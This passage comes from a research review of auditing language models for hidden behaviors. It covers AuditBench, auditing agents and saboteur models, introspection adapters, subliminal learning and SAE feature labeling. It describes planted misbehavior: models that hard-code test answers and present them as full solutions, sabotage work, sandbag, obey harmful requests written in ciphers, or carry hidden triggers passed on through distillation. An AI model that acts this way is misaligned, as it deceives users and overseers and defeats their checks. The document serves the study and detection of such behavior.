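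The advantage of the three best tools comes from the helper model. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it succeeded in about 35 percent of runs, no better than with chat alone.

These averages combine behaviors the agent nearly always finds with others it nearly always misses. With chat alone, it identified the animal-welfare behavior (withholding information from users who might harm animals) in 60 of 64 runs. On one group of targets, it identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. Much of this difference comes from how often each behavior appears. A grader used in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* found flattery in over 80 percent of one target's answers to everyday prompts, but found another target's special praise for Anthropic researchers in only about 0.01 percent. An agent can't describe a behavior it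 never sees, so many of the failures with chat alone are untested misses.

The scoring is generous in that a run counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. The grader knows the answer and can pick out the right guess, but a developer with the same list would have to work out which guess to believe, if any.

Batch text completion also benefits from words that the researchers supplied. They planted the behavior in half of the targets by training on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed it, and in the other half by training on sample conversations in which the assistant behaves that way. Text completion succeeded in 87 and 83 percent of runs on the two groups of document-trained targets. Since its overall success rate is 58 percent, its average on the conversation-trained targets must be about 31 percent.

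The likely reason is that a model trained on thousands of reports about its own fault will tend to write another one when given the opening of a document. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training comes with no such reports, so 31 percent is probably the better guide to how this tool would do on such faults.

Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, made the agent slightly worse overall. It takes short written instructions for scenarios, called seeds, and has a model act each one out with the target over several turns. AuditBench used the first version with its 106 default seeds, most of which give the target a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. When the agent read Petri's results, it succeeded more often on deference to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but less often on animal welfare (37, down from 60).

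The transcripts of those runs suggest why. Agents that read Petri's summaries probed the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents otherwise almost never raised. This resembles fixation on an early hypothesis, except that the hypothesis came from a list of concerns someone else had written. Petri's default seeds weren't written to cover these 14 behaviors, so the 30.9 percent doesn't show how well Petri works in general.

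### From evidence to the right hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A language model that had been told the planted behavior read each tool's output and judged whether it would point an auditor toward that behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Hindsight may explain part of the gap, because a judge that has been told the answer can spot clues that an investigator would not. The researchers tried to limit this by telling the judge to ignore signals that a busy auditor would miss.

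Sometimes the agent doesn't use a good tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sometimes a tool misleads the agent, as when honesty steering makes targets report faults they don't have. The failures that matter most here are those in which the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

One example is the agent that saw latents about input and output formats in competitive programming but kept asking about puzzles. In the planted behavior, the target responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that returns the expected test answers and presenting it as a full solution. To find this from the label "input and output formats", the agent needed to think of a way to cheat with test cases and then set a problem that couldn't be solved honestly, and the label suggests neither step.

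Another target becomes drastically peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries describe the escalating enthusiasm outright, yet agents that read them reported sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model should become less peppy if the user asks for bluntness, while this one should keep getting peppier. AI safety researchers have a standard category for sycophancy but none for rising pep, and the agents chose the familiar category.

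This is a mild form of an unnamed miss. The agents mislabeled the behavior even though they could easily have described it in seven words and the evidence was already in plain English. It's only one example, but agents that make this mistake are unlikely to do better with a behavior that takes a paragraph to describe.

The agent did best when a tool's output named the topic of the planted behavior. For the target that opposes AI regulation, the SAE showed latents about AI governance and regulation, and the agent's success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. An activation verbalizer, a model that describes another model's activations in text, raised it to 14 of 16. For the target that praises Anthropic researchers, none of the activation-based tools helped. But when the target generated the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified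 the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably use the same evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may partly close as agents improve.

### Behaviors that begin as sentences

Every behavior in AuditBench began as a description in English. To create training data, the researchers put the description into a prompt and had a language model act out the behavior or write documents about it. They also gave the description to the grader and to the model that checked whether the planting had worked.

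AuditBench's 14 behaviors started as a written list, so an auditor built on a similar model is guaranteed to have concepts for all of them. AuditBench can therefore measure untested misses and, to a lesser extent, unnamed ones such as the rising pep. It can't measure untaught or indescribable misses because none of its behaviors would produce them, so even a perfect score would be no evidence about them. The hidden-objective game has the same limit because its 52 errors also started as a written list.

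Some of the AuditBench models learned a behavior that the researchers hadn't meant to teach. The researchers scanned 11,060 transcripts of agents' investigations for behavior that nobody had planted. In 20 percent of the transcripts, the target finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply too. This happened because the training data for some of the models contained a mistake: about 11 percent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments, so the current results don't include this fault.

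The fault was easy to notice and describe, but agents had no reason to report it on the benchmark, because the published instructions are to ignore formatting artifacts and the grader credits only the planted behavior. Finding the fault took a separate scan for anything unplanned.

The scan also flagged other oddities, but they recurred in fewer than 1 percent of about 17,000 repeat samples, and the researchers suspect they were chance events. If the repeats used exactly the original prompts, the low recurrence is fairly strong evidence for this, because any trigger in the wording would still have been there. Auditors can also run this check without any idea of what the trigger might be.

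### What the SAE filter removes

AuditBench's SAE tool also misses any fault that shows up only on tokens whose latents have no common theme, because it discards those tokens.

There are good reasons to think the discarded tokens are mostly noise. One activation carries information about grammar, subject, tone and much else, so there is no reason to expect its 50 most active latents to share a theme. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.4 by testing 11 values on 12 targets. They had a judge rate whether the remaining latents pointed to the planted behavior, and kept the value that worked best. Lower cutoffs let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many useful tokens.

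But those 12 targets covered only six behaviors, all with English descriptions, and the judge looked for labels that pointed to those descriptions. The procedure would have favored the same cutoff whether or not the discarded tokens contained something that nobody could name. Most of what the filter removes is probably noise, but the tuning doesn't show whether all of it is. The researchers don't report comparing the discarded tokens in a target with the same tokens in the original model, which could reveal a change without anyone having to describe it.

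The filter also removes some themes that people can easily name. It is instructed to reject latents about a model's identity, its limitations or an assistant's style of communication, on the grounds that these appear everywhere. A fault in how an assistant treats its users might well show up in these latents.

Another limitation is that the company Goodfire trained the SAE on the original Llama model, before anyone planted a behavior. If the planting created a new direction in the activations, the SAE has no latent for it and would have to either spread it over old latents with unrelated labels or leave it in the reconstruction error, which the agent never sees.

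### Later agents

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's internal version of Petri, which uses many more seeds, on five models. Three of them had been trained to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, but on its own it exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who spent up to two hours working from its output classified all five models correctly.

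The agent had the vocabulary to describe the sabotage, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged it. Some transcripts even explicitly stated the target's hidden goal. But the agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of summaries into one report, because even the two harmless models misbehaved in many unrelated ways. It would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with Anthropic's better-behaved public model instead.

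The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and the scores for bizarre behavior were especially useful. A judge can rate behavior as bizarre even if no one has described the fault in advance, but it still has to detect that the transcript is odd.

Other new tools rely even more on what researchers already suspect. Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) takes a researcher's description of a behavior and measures how often and how severely the behavior occurs across many generated scenarios. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents an auditor that tests command-line agents by playing a malicious user whose requests are based on real cases of harm. Tools like these can reduce the number of behaviors missed for lack of testing within a known area of concern, but a person has to supply the concept first.

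Another approach is to train the target to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with several hundred copies of one model, each with a known planted behavior. They trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes every copy describe its own behavior when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new target built from the same original model.

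On AuditBench, an agent using this adapter succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool in the comparison. That comparison appears to predate the corrected models, on which batch text completion reaches 58 percent, so it is unclear whether the adapter is ahead.

The adapter's results on less familiar targets are more informative. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that comply with harmful requests if the user writes them in a cipher. The adapter's reports led to a correct identification of the behavior in 58 percent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. They never mentioned the cipher that triggered it, probably because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the targets had not learned to write. With a copy of the chocolate model, the adapter reported 16 of the 52 behaviors but never their cause, the aim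 of pleasing reward models. English has words for both the cipher and the aim, so missing vocabulary does not explain these omissions.

The researchers also tested the adapter on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose, and that ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. For these models, 33 percent of the adapter's answers reported some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 16 percent for other misbehaving models. None of the answers described the specific behavior correctly. A grader that requires a matching description would fail these answers, but a developer could use them as a warning.

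All the adapter's training answers are English sentences that researchers already had. The reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge* has much the same limitation, because people can train it only on questions whose answers they know. If no sentence fits a behavior, the adapter might well produce the closest sentence from its training.

A newer method, *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026), enlarges the training set because adapters tend to memorize the models they train on. It averages the weights of two trained copies to make a new model, then combines their two descriptions into one and uses that as the correct answer. This raised the rate at which an adapter correctly described AuditBench behaviors by 4.7 percentage points. The method still relies on written descriptions, and it assumes that the averaged model does roughly what the combined description says. The gain suggests that this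 assumption holds well enough to be useful for behaviors that were first written as sentences.

Every published audit appears to have used a target whose behavior and any trigger can be described briefly. Researchers probably choose such targets largely for convenience, since one sentence is enough to generate the training examples, check that the behavior was planted, and grade the auditor's reports. They could do all three without a description. For example, they could use a small network with random weights to select the prompts on which the target misbehaves, then score the auditor on how well it predicts the target's responses to new prompts.

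## Experiments on signals and concepts that people and models do not share

Audits of planted behaviors can't show whether models use distinctions that people lack, but a few other experiments test this more directly. Most come from research on training or teaching, not auditing. The most surprising result is subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported and named in 2025.

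### A preference in lists of numbers

In the experiment, researchers give one copy of a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. Then they train a second copy, the student, on what remains. The student never receives the prompt about owls, but when the researchers ask for its favorite animal, it says "owl" more often than before training. A control student, trained on lists from a copy without the prompt, does not show this increase.

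Cloud and colleagues ran their main tests on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, through a training service that is no longer available. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) checked the result on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They collected 30,000 answers from each teacher and trained students on 10,000 that passed the filter. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In one Qwen experiment, the teacher favored Donald Trump. Its student named Trump in about 78 percent of answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control student. But even in Qwen, students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

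### Detecting the signal

People can't see the preference by reading the lists, and the usual automated readers can't either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues showed the lists to language-model judges and also put hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt, and neither test revealed the animal. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher with a preference for pandas from control lists. Its AUC was 0.53, which means that, given one random list of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's list 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Hadley and Gultepe also looked at the original model's activations as it processed such lists and found no trace of the animal. An auditing tool that labels whatever is active while a model reads its training data would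 therefore miss the preference.

The signal is there, though, or the student could not learn from it. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, found a way to add it up. The method uses a pretrained model, the version that exists before developers train it to act as an assistant. Amram places a list x after a short text that describes an assistant who loves owls, and computes the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the list. The same calculation with a description of an assistant who loves trains gives a second probability, and the two yield a score:

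Λ(x) = log P(x | owls) − log P(x | trains)

A positive score favors owls. The score is barely informative for a single list (AUC 0.62), but summing it over 30 lists raises the AUC to 0.96. When Amram instead asked language models which of the two prompts had produced the same lists, GPT-4.1 reached 0.68 and the model that wrote the lists reached 0.61.

The same two models gave an odder result when the choice was between a teacher that loved owls and one with no special prompt. Their AUCs over 30 lists were 0.21 and 0.02. An AUC of 0.02 means that the model's scores separated the two groups of lists almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, so the model detected a difference but mistook each group for the other.

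A second experiment is closer to an audit. Amram told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, so it should act helpful and honest. The model then gave ordinary advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about too much change from a cashier, and Amram filtered out anything suspicious. Across 30 answers, the probability score distinguished this model from one without the prompt with an AUC of 0.94, while the two prompted classifiers scored 0.48 and 0.36. An auditor could use such a score to test a suspicion even when readers can find no evidence for it in the transcripts. But someone has to have the suspicion first, because the method only compares descriptions that a person has already written.

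Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do without even that. If a model wrote the data under some prompt s*, then on average no other prompt makes the data more probable, so in principle one can recover s* by searching for the prompt s that minimizes

L(s) = average of −log p(answer | question, s)

Searching all possible wordings of the prompt is infeasible. Hu and colleagues tried seven standard methods, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples and scores, and none named the animal in any of 20 runs. In their own method, they first replace the prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tune them to make the data as probable as possible. They then ask the same model to state its system prompt in words and keep the sentences that best predict the data. This method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

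The model can therefore translate a signal that nobody can read into plain English. However, the teacher's preference came from an English sentence, as did every behavior in AuditBench. When Hu and colleagues instead created the preference by altering the teacher's activations, recovery became much less reliable and the recovered prompts were less fluent. A fault that arises by accident in training is probably more like a preference created through activations than one that came from a sentence.

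### How numbers can carry a preference

The leading explanation comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behavior in some direction. Blank and colleagues argue that the teacher's prompt acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns the vector. They measure both sides as average changes in activations:

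v_teacher = activations with the owl prompt − activations with a neutral prompt

v_student = activations after training − activations before training

The two vectors grow more alike during training. Undoing the student's change along v_student removes more than half of the student's new preference. Removing v_teacher while the teacher writes its lists leaves students trained on those lists with almost no preference.

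This would explain why the filter fails. Adding a vector for owls makes a model talk about owls, but it also slightly shifts every other output, including which digit comes next. These shifts depend on arbitrary details of that model's weights. The filter removes mentions of owls but not these shifts. A student model with the same weights can reproduce the shifts by acquiring the same vector, which also makes it favor owls.

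The same shifts would not correspond to owls in a model with different weights, which is why transfer normally needs a shared starting model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with a teacher trained to count letters. A student of the same model, Qwen3.6-35B, improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent accuracy on letter counting after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another family, Nemotron, stayed at about 9.5 percent, although it reached 80.9 percent when trained on letter counting directly.

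Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the shifts are accidental. They might instead be a faint but meaningful signal. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should weaken such a signal. But when Hadley and Gultepe added noise to the weights that the teacher and student share, transfer became stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

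Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about when students learn a steering vector. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students learned one only if the researchers had steered the teacher with one. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without any matching vector. The two sets of experiments are not fully comparable, because they mostly used different models, and Hadley and Gultepe took their reference vectors from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the teacher's prompt. But these differences less easily explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they trained a vector directly on the prompted teachers' lists. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their vector does not account for the whole effect.

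Other results suggest that the signal isn't entirely accidental. Amram could partly detect one model family's hidden prompts using another family's pretrained model, most clearly for the secret wish to harm. That case involved prose, where faint differences of style may carry over between models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's favorite among 30 colors often makes the student favor related colors too. This result fits the vector explanation well, since related colors probably have similar vectors.

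The transfer of a preference from teacher to student is fragile. Most of these experiments train the student through a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter, whose size is set by its rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect peaks at a middling rank and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. The effect also depends on the system prompt. One student whose teacher loved wolves named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt, against a baseline of 8.9 percent. An auditor who left out that prompt would have concluded that this student was nearly normal.

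### Traits that are harder to put into words

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the channel that carries a love of owls, which is easy to name, can also carry something that is not easy to name. Their main experiment comes close to the kind of target that audits have lacked. They generated a tiny network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to imitate it. The teacher reached an R² of 0.92, where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction.

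The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to general questions. The researchers removed all digits and all task-related words from these and trained a student on the rest. The student reached an R² of 0.38, while the best simple linear formula scores 0.27, so it had learned part of the mapping's irregular shape. This worked only when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. Students that learned from the text alone scored 0.00, though they did learn to answer with four whole numbers.

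No prompt the researchers tried conveyed the mapping. With a description of the network's structure, the untrained model's error was more than twice that of always guessing the average, and with 128 worked examples it was still slightly worse than that guess. The network's 420 weights describe the mapping completely, and at 16 bits each they take about 6,700 bits, fewer than seven one-line labels. The list of weights would fit on a page and a program could use it at once, but a person who read it would learn almost nothing about what the model does.

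The experiment had no auditor, and the prompt contained an open request for "the secret learned neural mapping". Dubiński and colleagues did plant a hidden trigger in another teacher, but it was one that people can describe in a few words. That teacher answered in French whenever the prompt included a woman's name. Students that learned only from its number lists answered in French on 23.5 percent of such prompts and never on others.

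Defenders may be able to find an inherited trait without guessing it first. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have one teacher write data for several different tasks, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on each. Every copy's weights change in its own way as it learns its task, but the teacher's hidden trait should push all of them in nearly the same direction. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary in each direction, the estimate of the trait is

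û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the copies differ and leaves the direction that is consistent across them. The researchers then exaggerate that direction in a model until the trait shows. When the trait is a preference for an animal, the model starts to mention that animal in answers to unrelated questions.

The search uses no words, but someone then has to recognize and describe what the exaggerated model is doing. Egan and colleagues note that their formula returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, and that a person must interpret it. An exaggerated random mapping would probably look like noise. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits by comparing the student's weight changes with directions that stand for particular words, so its search is limited to those words.

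### Image features that people overlook

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had found a similar effect in image classifiers years earlier, in 2019. They altered photographs so slightly that people did not notice, but a classifier put each one in the wrong category. They then gave each photograph the classifier's wrong label, so all the labels looked wrong to people. A new classifier trained only on these photographs still classified about 44 percent of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It must have learned patterns that help predict the true categories but that people overlook.

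Two studies from 2023 suggest that these patterns are less widely useful to machines, and less hidden from people, than they had seemed. Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns are of little use to networks that learn by other methods, such as training without labels. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of altered images and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, so they are at least slightly sensitive to such changes.

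### New words for a model's concepts

If a model has a concept without a name, researchers can try naming it and asking the model what the name means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put into practice the proposal from the earlier position paper on neologisms, or newly coined words. A language model represents each word or part of a word in its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new embedding to Gemma 3 4B and left the rest of the model unchanged.

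To teach the word, they took 700 questions and added a request to each, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new word. A stronger model wrote answers that fitted the intended concept. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, making these answers more probable and the model's usual answers less probable. The researchers tried seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers. On average, the new word moved the model's behavior 92 percent of the way from its default to the training examples.

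The researchers then asked the model to define the word, although its training had included no definitions. They asked it twelve questions, such as what kind of responses the word describes, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, condense the replies into one instruction. In one reply about the word for wrong answers, Gemma compared such answers to "a digital shrug". To test a definition, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the behavior returned. On average, the definitions produced 83 percent of the intended change. They did worst on the concept of using the word "like" a lot, for which the new word produced 103 percent of the intended change and its definition 32 percent.

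This test checks whether a definition works on the model, and a definition can pass it without making sense to people. For example, the researchers trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a recipe for tiramisu shrank to little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word had an even larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the training. Its median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

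Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes them as consistent for the model but making little sense to people. That seems a bit strong for "lack", which at least suggests that something is missing. Many of the stranger examples, such as "tiny" for wrong answers, may be left over from the word each embedding started from. Each new embedding starts as a copy of an ordinary word's, and for wrong answers, flattery and the overuse of "like", that word was "single". The synonyms Gemma gave for these three concepts include "tiny", "unrivaled" and "solitary", which fit "single" much better than they fit the concepts. Most of these synonyms also have only a weak effect on the model's behavior. "Lack" can't be explained this way, because its embedding started from a neutral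 word with no obvious connection to it.

The method has the same limitation as AuditBench, since nearly all the concepts started as English instructions to the model that wrote the examples. The exception is a word for answers to which Gemini gives a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define that concept only by referring to Gemini, and they couldn't sort answers by it themselves. Gemma still learned it fairly well, producing such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. A model can therefore learn a usable word for a distinction that people cannot apply, but the word's success doesn't show what those answers have in common.

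### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

The AlphaZero study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for concepts that only the machine had and tried to teach them to people. Its researchers treat a concept as a unit of knowledge: something that helps solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations, and they solve

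minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to the concept's constraints

As in the loss of an SAE, the term ‖v‖₁ keeps most entries of v at zero. To find the concept behind a plan, the researchers require activations to score higher along v in the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred than in a line it rejected. They don't need to name the concept beforehand.

The researchers then filter the concepts for novelty. They compare the activations that AlphaZero's games and human games produce in AlphaZero's network, and keep concepts with information that appears only in the activations from AlphaZero's games. This shows only that an idea is rare in human play, since a grandmaster might know it but seldom use it.

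A second filter keeps only concepts that the researchers can teach to another network that doesn't already have them. This excludes indescribable concepts almost by design. If a learner can pick up a concept from a modest set of examples, those examples are a compact description of it, at least for that learner. A rule that depends on millions of arbitrary weights couldn't pass, because a few examples would leave most of it undetermined. The filter makes sense for a study whose aim is to teach, but we can't learn from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond teaching.

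People may still be unable to learn a concept that passes the filter. Subliminal learning shows that a network can learn a lot from examples that mean nothing to people, if it is similar enough to the teacher. The researchers therefore tested whether the four grandmasters could learn the concepts that passed. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue their kingside attack. AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in positions like this, all four grandmasters chose its moves more often than before.

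The study had no control group of players who spent the same time on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement could come from practice, or from learning that the study's answers tend to be quiet moves that look wrong. The result is decent evidence that strong players can learn to predict AlphaZero better, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted.

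The players' comments suggest that they understood the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. A plan such as "regroup on the queen's side" is also easy to state in English. The players may have lacked a sense of when to use such a plan, which is the part most likely to need examples.

### Which kinds of miss the experiments demonstrate

An auditor who missed the inherited preferences or the French-speaking backdoor would have missed them because they never tested an input that reveals them. Asking about animals or including a woman's name, under the right system prompt, would have been enough.

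The number lists are the best evidence here for an indescribable distinction, although the distinction is in training data rather than in a deployed model's behavior. Nobody has found a rule about the numbers themselves that separates an owl-loving teacher's lists from others. The closest to a short description is "lists that become more probable when this model is told it loves owls", and applying it requires the model. The overlooked image features are similar, except that people respond to them slightly. Dubiński and colleagues' random mapping falls between an unnamed and an indescribable miss, because it has a short description that only a computer can use.

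Most of the neologism experiments don't involve a missing concept. For example, people already have a word for brevity, so the label "lack" would mislead an auditor about a behavior that the auditor could easily have described. The word for answers to which Gemini assigns a high probability is a better candidate for an untaught or indescribable miss, but nobody has tried to teach people that distinction, so we can't yet tell which it is.

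The work on AlphaZero's concepts is the only evidence here of people learning concepts that they had missed before being taught. Those people were four of the best chess players in the world, and anyone can check who wins a chess game. An auditor learning a target model's unfamiliar concepts from examples would seldom have such a clear test of whether it had learned them correctly.

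## Measurements of internal features that resist labels

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew what they had put into a model and tested whether anyone could find it. With SAEs, researchers can instead try to label every latent and count the failures. A latent without a good label may track a distinction that people have no concept for, but there are more ordinary explanations, and researchers can't tell from the count alone which one applies.

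### How researchers make and score a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure. They run ten million tokens of text through a model and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they show another language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description. This costs about $200 for a million latents. A language model acting as a scorer then reads the label and some new snippets, and predicts which snippets activate the latent. Its accuracy is the label's score. The scorer judges whole snippets in a version called detection, and whether the right tokens are marked in a version called fuzzing.

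*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own latent. Suppose one labeling model describes the first latent as "places and institutions", another describes it as "words that begin with 'sta'", and a scorer tests both labels on ten invented snippets.

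| Snippet | Latent active? | Prediction from "places and institutions" | Prediction from "words that begin with 'sta'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last train left the station | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| there was static on the line | Yes | No | Yes |
| she has a degree from Stanford | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a stack of old plates | Yes | No | Yes |
| rain emptied the stadium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the state of Ohio | No | Yes | Yes |
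| the hospital board met on Friday | No | Yes | No |
| bake for twenty minutes | No | No | No |
| he laughed at his own joke | No | No | No |
| prices fell again in May | No | No | No |

The label about places is right for six of ten snippets, a score of 0.6. Coin tosses would score at least that high 38 percent of the time. The label about spelling scores 0.9, which coin tosses would match or beat about 1 percent of the time. The same latent can therefore look meaningless or clear depending on who labels it.

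The better label is still wrong about "state", and only one snippet reveals the mistake. Researchers usually draw the silent snippets at random, and few of those would contain "state", so in practice this label would score close to 1.

Labels also depend on which snippets the labeling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that if it sees only the strongest activations, its labels fit those but miss weaker ones, and if it sees the whole range, its labels tend to be too broad. Snippets of 32 tokens also can't reveal a latent that tracks something over several pages. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the latents never activated in the ten million tokens, though the share was only 1 percent on text closer to the SAE's training data. A latent for the rare trigger of a hidden behavior might well be among those that never activate.

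### The spread of scores

Labels for SAE latents score high on average. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, labeled 200 latents chosen at random, and tested each label on 100 snippets. The average score was 0.90, and since no score can exceed 1, at most one latent in five can have scored 0.5 (chance) or lower. Labels for individual neurons score much lower. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average of 0.565 for 100 neurons in an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models.

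People who read the snippets themselves rate SAE latents less favorably. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to sort all 16,384 latents of an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They judged the labels good for 45 to 51 percent of latents, found no coherent pattern in another 43 to 46 percent, and in 5 to 9 percent found a pattern that the labeling models had missed.

These percentages are rough because each researcher reached a final verdict on only 85 to 106 latents by hand, and a simple classifier extended the verdicts to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both sets of verdicts with more careful ones on 233 latents. The researchers' verdicts had macro-F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Many of the 233 latents were chosen because they were difficult, so the classifier may have done better on others.

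Results from the same 233 latents may help explain why scores and people disagree. A rule based only on automatic measures accepted 58 percent of the incoherent latents as well explained. But its cutoff was lenient. It required an average score of only 0.35, which is below the score expected from guessing, so a stricter rule would probably have rejected more of them.

### Readable labels for random directions

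A good label for a feature doesn't show that the model uses the distinction the label describes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the labels for these SAEs' features scored about as well as those for trained models.

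Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but made parts of the SAE random. In one variant, they forced each latent's decoder direction to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. Another variant used a fixed random encoder, the part that largely determines which inputs activate each latent. Its labels scored lower, but those for about 30 percent of its latents still scored above 0.7.

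Text is full of topics and repeated phrases, so even a random direction will sometimes respond mostly to one of them. But stricter tests separate learned latents from random directions. For *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies SAEs to predictions about clinical trials, researchers had one language model name each feature and a second use the name to find the passages where the feature was active. The second model succeeded for 46 percent of SAE latents, 25 percent of neurons and 20 percent of random directions. In a harder version of the test, the figures were 25, 7 and 4 percent.

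Some of what SAE training finds is structure in the text that the model may not use. Unlabeled latents could be just as unimportant to the model, so a raw count of them is weak evidence about missing concepts.

### Testing for a pattern without writing a label

A low label score can mean either that the latent has no pattern or that its pattern is hard to put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by dropping the label. They show a person or a language model five snippets, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. The evaluator has to recognize the pattern but doesn't have to describe it. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time.

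The researchers took 56 latents from SAEs at four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and did the human part of the test themselves. Their accuracy averaged 65 percent. It was over 80 percent for a third of the latents and under 30 percent for one in seven, which they count as uninterpretable.

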